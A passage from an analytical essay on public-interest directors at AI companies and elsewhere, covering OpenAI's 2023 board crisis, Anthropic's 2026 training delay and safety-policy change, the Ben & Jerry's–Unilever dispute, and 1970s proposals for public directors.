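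Startups pay in stock because they can't afford to match large companies' salaries. In February 2024 OpenAI completed a deal that let employees sell shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so an employee's stake had nearly tripled in value.

OpenAI was already preparing this deal when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Outside investors began to pull out and considered valuing OpenAI's stock at zero. Employees who threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned were therefore protecting their own money as well as supporting a leader many of them admired.

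The chapter also suggests, explicitly as speculation, that the directors did not see the threat coming because they were too far removed from the staff. They had no shareholders to keep happy and took little part in daily operations, so they may have lacked the information they needed to predict how strongly employees and Microsoft would react.

The theory gives too little weight to employees who want their company to be more careful. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people joined Anthropic because of specific responsible practices, and that rivals became interested in those practices after losing recruits over them. Amodei has an obvious interest in saying this, but some employees have made personal sacrifices to act on such views. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers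 broke with Anthropic in 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

The company could also lose staff if a director approves a dangerous release. The pressure on directors depends on who would leave and how hard they would be to replace. If the engineers who train the largest models want to move fast and the safety researchers want to slow down, a board that thinks mainly about the next product will worry more about losing the engineers.

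Employees may also depend less on their stock after selling some of it. The Information reported in June 2026 that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had already cashed out about $14 billion. Someone who has sold enough shares to buy a house and retire has less to lose from a six-month delay and can more easily afford to resign in protest.

### What directors know comes from executives

Public-interest directors usually work part time, and many have demanding jobs elsewhere, so like other directors they rely on what executives tell them. Anthropic's trustees, for example, receive reports from the company's staff on a new model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards before the company releases it. The trustees depend on the staff to test for the right dangers and describe the results fairly.

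At OpenAI, information sometimes did not reach the board. Helen Toner, who was a director until the upheaval of November 2023, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" built on technology that was largely available already, so its executives may not have expected it to matter much, and they may not have meant to hide it from the board. But they were still deciding which events were important enough to tell the directors about, and they misjudged one of the most important product launches in the industry's history.

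Elon Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in 2026, revealed more about what OpenAI's directors knew. In an October 2025 deposition, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had been OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, described a 52-page memo he had written for the board's independent members. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. The independent directors could check what Altman told them largely because other executives were willing to contradict him.

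Better information would solve only part of the problem. Weiss distinguishes conflict problems, in which people see a danger but put profit or another goal first, from competence problems, in which people want to avoid harm but fail to recognize it or choose the wrong response. Replacing investors' directors with disinterested outsiders helps with conflict problems but can make competence problems worse, because outsiders usually know less than the people who built the technology.

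In the pathogen example, an honest former diplomat with no stake in the company may be unable to tell whether the testers used a realistic experiment, while a founder on the same board who understands the experiment very well may stand to lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a delay. Weiss thinks the product and its risks partly determine who makes the better decision. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, two technical experts on the OpenAI Foundation's board, are better placed than most outsiders to question a founder's account, but they can only ask about tests they know exist.

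### Weighing a delay against a less careful rival

These kinds of dependence can change the mind of a director who cares only about safety. Suppose such a director thinks that releasing the biology model now would carry a 1 percent chance of disaster, and that six months of work on its safeguards would cut this to 0.5 percent. If nothing else changed, the director should vote to wait.

Suppose the delay might drive investors and engineers to a rival that would build a similar model with a 3 percent chance of disaster. If they stay, the risk is 0.5 percent. With a 10 percent chance that they leave, the average risk after a delay is 0.75 percent, which is still lower than the risk of releasing now. With a 30 percent chance that they leave, the average rises to 1.25 percent, and waiting is more dangerous. The two options are equally risky at 20 percent.

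The break-even point depends heavily on how careless the director believes the rival to be:

| Chance of disaster from the rival's model | Chance of losing funds and staff at which waiting stops being safer |
|---|---|
| 1% | Never, unless the loss is certain |
| 2% | 33% |
| 3% | 20% |
| 6% | 9% |

A director who thinks the rival is reckless will therefore give in to a fairly small threat. No one has to bribe or dismiss this director, who would sincerely vote for what looked like the safer choice. So someone who wants the release only has to persuade the director that the rival is reckless or that the staff are restless. Directors usually learn about both mainly from the company's executives.

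The calculation also assumes that the rival would not build its model without the extra money and engineers. Suppose the rival will release its model whatever happens, and that gaining these resources would raise the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 3.5 percent. If the company releases its model now, the two models together carry a risk of about 4 percent. If it waits and then collapses, only the rival's 3.5 percent remains, so waiting is safer even if everyone leaves.

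Amodei would probably object that this leaves out a careful company's good influence on its competitors. If other companies copy its safety practices, its collapse would make all of their models more dangerous. This influence matters, but a director who gives it enough weight could justify almost any release that keeps the company in the lead.

Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* recounts that in 2022 Anthropic held back an early version of Claude because it feared starting an arms race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months and said Anthropic had clearly lost business because of it. But Anthropic survived, and investors later gave it billions of dollars. This gives directors at least one reason to ask for evidence when they are told that their company would not survive a delay.

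### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it follows people's intentions and values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic might extend it if progress was too slow. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved.

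This suggests that dependence on outsiders does not always force AI companies to hurry. On average, more than $8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due every six weeks. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The prospectus also described AI that helps build better AI as central to Anthropic's plans, and warned that the company could lose to its rivals without such AI.

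Investors did not punish the company either. Nolan reported that its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. This is weak evidence that investors value safety, because many of them already knew about a delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) described a passage in the prospectus that was probably about the same delay. Rumors that Anthropic had found new ways to break encryption were also circulating that weekend.

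Investors also had a selfish reason to approve the delay. If a competitor stole Anthropic's next model, the company would lose much of the value of a very expensive asset, so better security protects both profits and the public. A delay that protected only outsiders would be a harder test of whether investors would approve.

The delay is weak evidence of the power of public-interest directors, because there is no sign that they were behind it. In the passage announcing it, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that "we" had decided to require a higher standard, without mentioning the board or the trust. The trustees may have encouraged the decision in private, but the public account attributes it to the company's leaders, who already had the staff's attention, the best information and a majority of the general vote.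 The episode is good evidence that Anthropic can withstand a delay when its executives want one, but it doesn't show what would happen if the directors wanted to wait and the executives did not.

It is also unclear how much the delay achieved. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the essay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but thought it did not go far enough. Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

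#### The weaker promise of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise that had been in its safety policy since 2023, to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while its competitors went ahead.

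Kaplan's reasoning is much like that of the director who fears a less careful rival. It may be right, but it gives a company's competitors a large influence over its safety policy. The old rule would have required Anthropic to stop even if it was behind, but under the new one a strong competitor can be a reason to continue.

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, so the people who represent the public had a part in this change. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees and directors were persuaded by the argument about competitors or felt they had no realistic alternative. Those two explanations may not be very different for a company that depends on remaining among the leading AI developers.

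Anthropic's conduct during the rest of the year was mixed. According to The Next Web, it withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for a coordinated industry-wide slowdown, and then released the model. In September, shortly after Amodei had again urged companies to slow down, three people with knowledge of the plans told reporters that Anthropic was considering a new release to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, 2026).

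The November delay was voluntary, and Anthropic could reverse it just as freely. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had complained about earlier slowdowns of this kind in an interview with Fortune (2026), asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions." Under the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, outsiders could at least know in advance when the company was supposed to stop.

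### Whether the founders' pledges reduce their interest in profit

Anthropic's seven controlling founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. If they do, they will have less to gain from rushing a dangerous model, so the pledges are some evidence against the idea that everyone with power at Anthropic is motivated mainly by money.

The founders will still have a lot at stake. Each founder's shares were worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. The remaining fifth would be worth about $4 billion, so a 10 percent fall in the share price would cost each founder $400 million. Few people have ever had so much money depend on a single company's schedule, although someone with $4 billion has little need for more.

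Giving stock to charity also doesn't remove the interest in profit, because a charity that holds shares can do more good by its own standards when their price is high. A founder who wants the money to cure diseases may feel better about pushing for growth than one who wants to spend it on himself. A founder who gives shares away may also keep the right to vote them. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes the Anthropic shares of two charities.

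### Whether cash and a stock market listing make a company freer

A company with plenty of cash is freer to disappoint its investors. By this measure, Anthropic was in an unusually strong position at the end of 2026. Mowshowitz put its cash and investments at $131 billion before the public offering, and Zinner reports that the company expected about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale after costs. The total is about $248 billion, or three and a half times the computing bills due in the following year.

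The listing also removed a kind of pressure that OpenAI had faced from SoftBank. A single large investor can refuse to fund the next stage unless the company changes its rules. Thousands of small shareholders can't easily make such a demand together, and at Anthropic they can't outvote the founders. They have already paid for their shares, and if they sell, another investor buys the shares and no money leaves the company.

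Investors can drive down the share price, which hurts even a company with cash in the bank. Employees paid in stock become poorer and more open to offers from rivals, and new shares raise less money. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicts that if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot, analysts may call Anthropic slow and too cautious, and that Anthropic's executives will have to defend themselves to angry investors every quarter. Directors elected by the trust don't depend on those investors for their seats, but the executives who brief them will have faced the investors on earnings calls.

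Lenders and landlords look at a company's credit rating, which reflects how likely it is to pay its debts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026) notes that the companies building data centers for Anthropic care about its rating. Unlike shareholders, they gain little if a bold new model triples Anthropic's profits, so they have less reason to want reckless releases. But they want steady revenue for as long as their leases last, and one lease, for a site in Kentucky, runs for 20 years.

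Anthropic tries to limit this danger by planning for slow growth. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that the company decides how much computing power to buy by assuming demand will be near the bottom tenth of its forecasts. If demand turned out higher, Anthropic might lose some customers to competitors but could still pay its bills. A company that kept to this policy would also have some room for safety delays, since a delay reduces revenue as a weak market does.

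The directors' room to delay is likely to shrink. After the first year, the commitments due by the end of 2030 average about $117 billion a year, so the $248 billion would cover only a little more than two years of them. Anthropic's directors could vote for a six-month delay in 2027 and be confident that the company would survive it, but by 2029 the company may be able to afford the same delay only if the models it has already released are selling very well.

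## What happened when such directors used their power: Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI

Directors charged with protecting the public have openly defied a company's owners or executives in two well-documented cases. The first began in 2021 at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, then owned by the consumer goods group Unilever, and the second lasted less than a week at OpenAI in November 2023. Fried and Reiter know of only one other company, Anthropic, where self-appointed people can overrule investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit, so these two disputes provide most of the direct evidence. Fried discloses serving as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of them.

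### What Unilever gave up in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes as well as to sell ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and, to close the deal, accepted a board it could not control.

The board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to independent directors, who chose their own successors and whom only a majority of their own group could remove. The merger documents gave them three main powers:

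- They had primary responsibility for the company's historical social mission.
- They could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity."
- They decided how to divide the company's charitable giving, much of which went to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

Unilever kept control of everything else, including the finances, the operations and the choice of chief executive, who hired the staff. The independent directors could therefore block some decisions, but nobody in the company reported to them.

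For two decades, the directors and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to the directors, Unilever dropped the plan after they objected that it would devastate the local economy. The agreement left operations to Unilever, so the directors seem to have won more than their formal powers guaranteed. They did not go to court, although they considered suing at other times.

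### The decision to stop selling in the West Bank

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under license since the late 1980s, including in territory beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Around 2014, activists began pressing the independent directors to end sales there. The board, by then chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management in 2020 to plan a withdrawal from Israeli settlements. On July 19, 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022.

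The announcement also promised that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement." The chief executive had added this against the directors' wishes. The company's website staff reported to the chief executive, so the directors had to send their own statement to NBC News. Fried and Reiter think the directors opposed the promise partly because Israeli law forbids sellers to refuse customers based on where they are. On this view, the company could lawfully leave the West Bank only by leaving Israel altogether.

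At least half a dozen American states with laws against boycotting Israel ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who was buying Unilever shares, advised the company's chief executive to end the boycott and later joined its board.

Unilever could not dismiss the independent directors, so it acted without them. Zinger had sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by transferring to him everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the West Bank, including the rights to its Hebrew name. The directors' power over licensing no longer helped them, because Unilever had disposed of the business that needed the license. This was an example of resource dependence, since Unilever controlled the assets, staff and money.

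The directors sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled that December. They did not stop the sales in Israel, but Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups and agreed to buy from a Palestinian almond cooperative. A later amendment set the support for the almond farmers at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

The two sides then fought over the settlement. Mittal chose two groups to receive the first payment, Unilever refused to consent, and an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had withheld money and blocked their statements about Israel and Gaza, which Unilever denied. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, and said the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit.

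### How the owner replaced the board

Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum promptly rewrote Ben & Jerry's bylaws to include a nine-year term limit that also counted past service, which disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. The rest of the independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. Only the owner's two appointees remained on what had been a board of eight.

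The departed directors asked a federal court in Manhattan to undo these changes. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that on August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. Castel read the merger agreement as giving neither the directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who appoints and removes directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf for the missed payments.

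This was a problem of standing. The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order against anyone who broke it, but the owner chooses the person who runs Ben & Jerry's. If the directors can't sue in the company's name, the decision to sue may be left to the same people the company would be suing.

Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Their experience covers fields such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). Cohen argues that the company appointed them improperly, but a spokesperson says in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) that the appointments follow the merger agreement. The new directors owe their seats to Magnum's intervention, and they have seen what happened to the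 last group that defied an owner.

In counterclaims filed on September 4, Magnum accused Mittal of appointing friends to the board over independent candidates and of steering about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Mittal's lawyer called this a campaign to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinians, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). No court has ruled on the accusations. If they are true, Mittal's conduct is an example of the self-dealing that McDonnell and Rozenshtein thought an insulated board might engage in.

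In July 2026, meanwhile, the foundation warned that it could not keep operating without its funding, though Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, reported that Magnum called itself "firmly committed" to providing it. By December the foundation was planning to close by the end of the year. The litigation continues. Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, reported that the brand grew by more than 9 percent in the third quarter. If customers dislike the way Magnum treated the old board, this has not yet shown up in overall sales.

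### OpenAI, November 17 to 22, 2023

OpenAI's directors started with far more power than their counterparts at Ben & Jerry's. They controlled the whole company and apparently had a duty only to its mission. OpenAI had even advised its investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation."

On the morning of Friday, November 17, the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three independent directors, who held no stock in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

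At noon, on a video call without Brockman, the other directors told Altman that they had dismissed him as chief executive and removed him from the board. Microsoft, which owned 49 percent of the for-profit arm, learned of it only minutes before the public did. The board's stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which had made it harder for them to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. OpenAI said Brockman would stay at the company, but he resigned the same day.

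Up to this point, the directors' formal authority was all they needed. They had no shareholders to persuade, and no investor had a vote.

Microsoft publicly said it would keep working with OpenAI's new leaders but privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission." The director may have been legally right, but the investors did not need a legal claim to pressure the board, because OpenAI could not operate for long without their money and Microsoft's computers.

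Murati had moved to rehire Altman, as Fortune (2023) recounts, and on Sunday, November 19, the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. The four remaining directors told the staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that Microsoft also assured OpenAI's employees of jobs, so they could threaten to resign without risking unemployment.

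On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever publicly said he regretted taking part in the dismissal. That left three directors defending the decision.

The lack of a constituency mattered most here, because the directors had no organized group to support them against the staff. They had also told the public almost nothing about what Altman had done, so people who might have taken their side had little basis for doing so.

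The directors gave in on Wednesday, November 22. Altman returned as chief executive, and of the four people who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept a seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined the board. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman stayed off the board until March 2024, when an outside review of his dismissal was complete.

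### What the OpenAI directors were trying to do

The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale for this review. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. The firm's main finding was that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) reports that Taylor said the review also found the old board had acted in good faith but had not foreseen some of the instability that followed. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

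Much of the press coverage had described a fight over safety. Shortly before the dismissal, Altman had tried to remove Toner from the board over a research paper she co-wrote that partly criticized OpenAI's safety practices (OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies* repeats this from Bloomberg). Former directors testified at Musk's trial in 2026 that Altman had misled them.

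These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Because the board relied on Altman for much of what it knew, it might reasonably have dismissed him for being unreliable even if it had no worries about a particular product. But the more the decision was about honesty or personal dislike, the less evidence it provides about how public-interest directors behave when they think a model is dangerous.

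### The "double trouble" argument

Most commentators, including Levine-Schnur and Ofir, took the week at OpenAI as proof that public-interest directors do too little. They expected later boards to remember that the directors had lost.

Fried and Reiter accept that public-interest directors may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much. They call the result "double trouble" because the directors harm or endanger investors and also achieve the opposite of what they think their mission requires. If the directors advanced the mission at investors' expense, the arrangement might be working as its designers intended, but nobody benefits if they fail at both.

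The Ben & Jerry's directors decided to stop sales of the ice cream in the West Bank, but their decision led to a permanent right to sell it there. OpenAI's directors wanted to remove Altman, but he stayed and most of them left. Sutskever and Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded people at the company, later left to found competitors. "I'm not saying these people were bad people," Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Fried and Reiter object that nobody with money at risk could stop the directors, and they doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused either crisis.

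The losses to investors are harder to measure than the argument suggests. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value within a short period in July 2021, and Gioino puts the fall over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever had also just published disappointing results, and according to the headline of one news report they cite, rising commodity prices caused the fall. They also mention the resignation of Unilever's chief executive, but the report they cite links his departure to a "debacle" involving the drugmaker GSK as well as to Peltz's arrival. The boycott clearly hurt Unilever by bringing lawsuits, driving away investors and taking up managers' time, but it is unclear how much of the $10 billion loss it explains.

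OpenAI's investors came close to disaster but then did very well. The employees' share sale that the crisis had put in doubt went ahead three months later, at the $80 billion valuation. Fried and Reiter say only that the directors "endangered" these investors, not that they caused them a loss. That danger still matters to anyone deciding whether to invest.

The claim that the directors defeated their own missions also depends on what those missions were. If the Ben & Jerry's directors had done nothing, Zinger would probably have gone on selling in the West Bank. They turned a license that somebody could have ended later into a permanent right. That was a setback, but a smaller one than "the opposite" implies. They also won money for Palestinian farmers, though the directors say Unilever did not pay all of it. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest in a footnote that taking a stand may have mattered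 more to the directors than succeeding.

Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter demanding Altman's return and left OpenAI months later. The crisis may have hastened their departures, but they might have left anyway, and it is not obvious that the world became less safe when they took their concerns to new companies. Gioino reports that neither company adopted public-interest directors. Fried and Reiter could fairly treat this as a judgment against such directors by two people with direct experience of them.

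#### Two breakdowns in about 25 years

Fried and Reiter point out that both companies with fully insulated directors, whom investors could not remove, suffered a public meltdown. This record is less damning than it sounds, because Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its breakdown and OpenAI's hybrid structure more than four, for a total of about 25 years.

If breakdowns happen at random and at a steady rate, two in 25 years is consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with anything from one every four or five years to one a century. An investor might refuse the higher risk but hardly notice the lower one. The uncertainty is even wider because Ben & Jerry's, a subsidiary with one owner, has little in common with OpenAI, an AI laboratory that depends on Microsoft. Fried and Reiter concede that such directors might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely, and their conclusion that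 the arrangement is risky for investors doesn't depend on a precise rate.

#### Too much power or too little support

In both cases, the directors had strong legal power over one decision but almost no control over what happened next. Ben & Jerry's directors could refuse to renew a license, but they could not stop Unilever from giving the business away. OpenAI's directors could dismiss a chief executive but had no way to make anyone work for the next one. Fried and Reiter concede that the Ben & Jerry's directors may not have understood the limits of their power, and WilmerHale made a similar finding about OpenAI.

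The directors' weak support therefore explains the harm to both missions better than excess power does. If OpenAI's directors had been too powerful, Altman would have stayed dismissed. With trusted allies among the researchers, they might have learned before November 17 that most of the staff would follow Altman. They could then have built a stronger case or chosen a smaller step, such as limiting what he could do without their approval.

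Excess power is still the better explanation for what happened to Unilever. For more than four years, it had to deal with Ben & Jerry's directors whom it believed it could not remove and who had no reason to care about its shareholders. More support for the directors would have made this worse for Unilever. A well-organized group behind Mittal might have prolonged the dispute, though a group with different politics might have replaced her before the dispute started.

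The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the main trouble is too much power, Fried and Reiter are right to prefer an arrangement like Anthropic's, with an override that makes directors more cautious. But an override would only have ended the resistance of OpenAI's directors sooner. If the trouble is too little support, directors need allies and information, and an override could make them more timid. Ben & Jerry's now has something close to an override in practice, because Magnum found a way to clear the board by changing its bylaws. The court has yet to decide whether that was lawful.

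Neither explanation settles whether the directors deserved to win. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* objects that four people held such power over a company, and by extension over everyone else, and barely explained themselves. The public had no way to check whether they were right about Altman.

### The former directors' own conclusion

Toner and McCauley drew on their defeat to argue, in a 2024 essay for *The Economist*, that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and that governments must regulate them, as Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) reports. They had joined a board that was supposed to make self-governance work, and they had used its strongest power.

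Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' account. They said that WilmerHale had examined the claims, and that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. They had better access to Altman than most people, but they also got their seats through the settlement that brought him back.

Being on the losing side might have influenced Toner and McCauley's view of the limits of self-governance. Fried and Reiter come to a similar view, though they have little sympathy for what the directors did. They warn regulators not to rely on companies to install such directors voluntarily. If only one or two companies have them, they expect competitors to rush to take the profitable opportunities those companies give up.

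### The decisions nobody hears about

Both cases became famous because the directors and the company fell out in public. Directors may also persuade a chief executive privately to delay a product, or an executive may drop a risky plan because they would object to it. Neither leads to a lawsuit or a letter from 700 employees. If such private influence is common, public-interest directors are more useful than these two disputes suggest, but if it almost never happens, they are mostly a formality between crises. OpenAI's directors supervised its for-profit arm for more than four years before they dismissed Altman, and outsiders know very little about what they changed in that time.

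The Waterbury factory is one of the few quiet successes on record, and the evidence for it is the directors' own account. They gave it 14 years later in their complaint against Unilever, when they had a reason to show that their objections had once influenced the company. Directors who stay on good terms with a company rarely have a reason to tell anyone what they prevented.

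## Proposals to give public-interest directors a constituency

OpenAI's directors had no organized group behind them when they dismissed Sam Altman. Some reformers would let an outside body choose public-interest directors. This could be a government, a safety organization, the employees, the users, or a panel of citizens drawn by lot. To work as a constituency, the body would also have to give its director a mandate and information, support the director in a conflict, and be able to remove the director afterward. Americans debated several of these ideas in the 1970s, mainly in response to concerns about carmakers and oil companies.

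### The 1970s debate

In 1970 a group of activists who owned 12 shares of General Motors asked the other shareholders to add three public-interest directors to the board. The proposal won less than 3 percent of the vote, but legal scholars took an interest in the campaign, including Schwartz (1971) in *The Public-Interest Proxy Contest*. In 1971 GM appointed Leon Sullivan, a minister, as its first Black director.

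*Taming the Giant Corporation* (Nader, Green and Seligman, 1976) calls Sullivan the first director of any major American company to publicly oppose its management over apartheid. At GM's 1971 annual meeting, he supported the Episcopal Church's demand that the company leave South Africa. He also saw himself as responsible for GM's Black employees and dealers, and more Black staff began training for executive jobs. But his supporters had no votes on the board, and GM stayed in South Africa until 1986.

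In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), the law professor Christopher Stone proposed that a federal agency appoint "general public directors" to the boards of the largest companies. He also proposed letting a court appoint a "special public director" to a company that kept breaking the law, to stop it from offending again. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, had already done something similar by settling some cases on the condition that companies accept court-appointed outside directors. Critics said these settlements overrode both state law and the shareholders' right to choose the board.

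Nader and colleagues shared Stone's low opinion of existing boards. They surveyed the 100 largest industrial companies and found that more than 90 percent of directors either worked for the chief executive or were executives, bankers or lawyers from elsewhere. The Penn Central railroad's board approved new contracts for eight executives as a routine matter six hours before the company filed for bankruptcy in 1970.

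But they thought that the other directors could exclude Stone's appointees from decisions, and that the agency choosing the appointees might be biased. The first danger was realistic because about two-thirds of the 200 largest industrial companies had moved some of the board's powers to an executive committee, and insiders made up at least half of each committee. A public director could attend every board meeting and still miss the important decisions made in committee.

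Their own plan gave every director a public role. A board would have nine full-time directors with their own staff, and each would oversee one subject, such as consumer protection, the environment or employees' welfare. No director would be isolated, because all nine would have the same status. Any 100 shareholders could nominate candidates, and the company would pay for the campaigns.

Shareholders would have used cumulative voting, which lets them give all their votes to one candidate. With nine seats, a group with just over 10 percent of the shares could have guaranteed itself one director. The plan would have given these directors a clear mandate, good information and equality with their colleagues. But shareholders would still have elected the environmental director, so people who breathed a factory's smoke would have had no vote unless they bought stock.

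A separate part of the plan did give those people a vote. If three directors or 1 percent of the shareholders found that a company's practice was endangering public health, the affected community would hold a referendum on whether the practice could continue. This works for a factory because the people at risk live nearby, but an AI model that helps someone make a pathogen could endanger people in any country.

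Congress considered a similar idea in the Corporate Democracy Act of 1980, which did not pass. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Corporate Democracy Act and Big Business Day*, a critical account, the bill would have required at least nine directors to each look into one area of the company's conduct, such as technology assessment.

#### Objections from Blumberg and Conard

Phillip Blumberg, another law professor, had argued in 1973 that directors chosen by particular groups would turn the board into a place for political bargaining. Each director would defend the group that chose them, and nobody would look after the company as a whole. Nader and colleagues partly agreed. They thought labor representatives on West German boards took little interest in anything that did not directly affect workers and deferred to managers as much as American directors did.

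Alfred Conard was more cautious in *Reflections on Public Interest Directors* (1977). He wrote that the time for such directors might not have come, but that lawyers could no longer ignore the idea and should know why they favored or opposed it.

Jones and Goldberg (1982) later replied to the skeptics in *Governing the Large Corporation*. They conceded that government-appointed directors might not make companies behave better, but still saw a case for appointing them, because companies were already making social decisions that nobody had authorized, under a vague idea of social responsibility. In the earlier example of the biology model, a government-appointed director might judge the risk no more accurately than a founder would, but voters would at least have some indirect say in who made the decision.

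### Public directors in American finance

While reformers debated public directors for industrial companies, several financial institutions already had them. Their experience shows that it matters a great deal who chooses the directors.

#### The Federal Reserve Banks

Each of the 12 regional Federal Reserve Banks has nine directors. Local member banks elect three Class A directors to represent themselves and three Class B directors to represent the public. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors appoints three Class C directors, who also represent the public. The governors can remove any director.

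Class B and Class C directors formally have the same job, but a Class B director who wants another term needs the votes of banks that the Reserve Banks help supervise. In 2010, Congress took away the Class A directors' vote on who becomes a Reserve Bank's president but let the Class B directors keep theirs, which suggests it was not very concerned about their dependence on the banks.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the boards of the Federal Reserve Banks in 2011. It found that white men held 78 of the 108 seats in 2010 and that labor and consumer groups had less representation than business. It recommended that the Reserve Banks recruit directors more widely and publish more about how they handle conflicts of interest.

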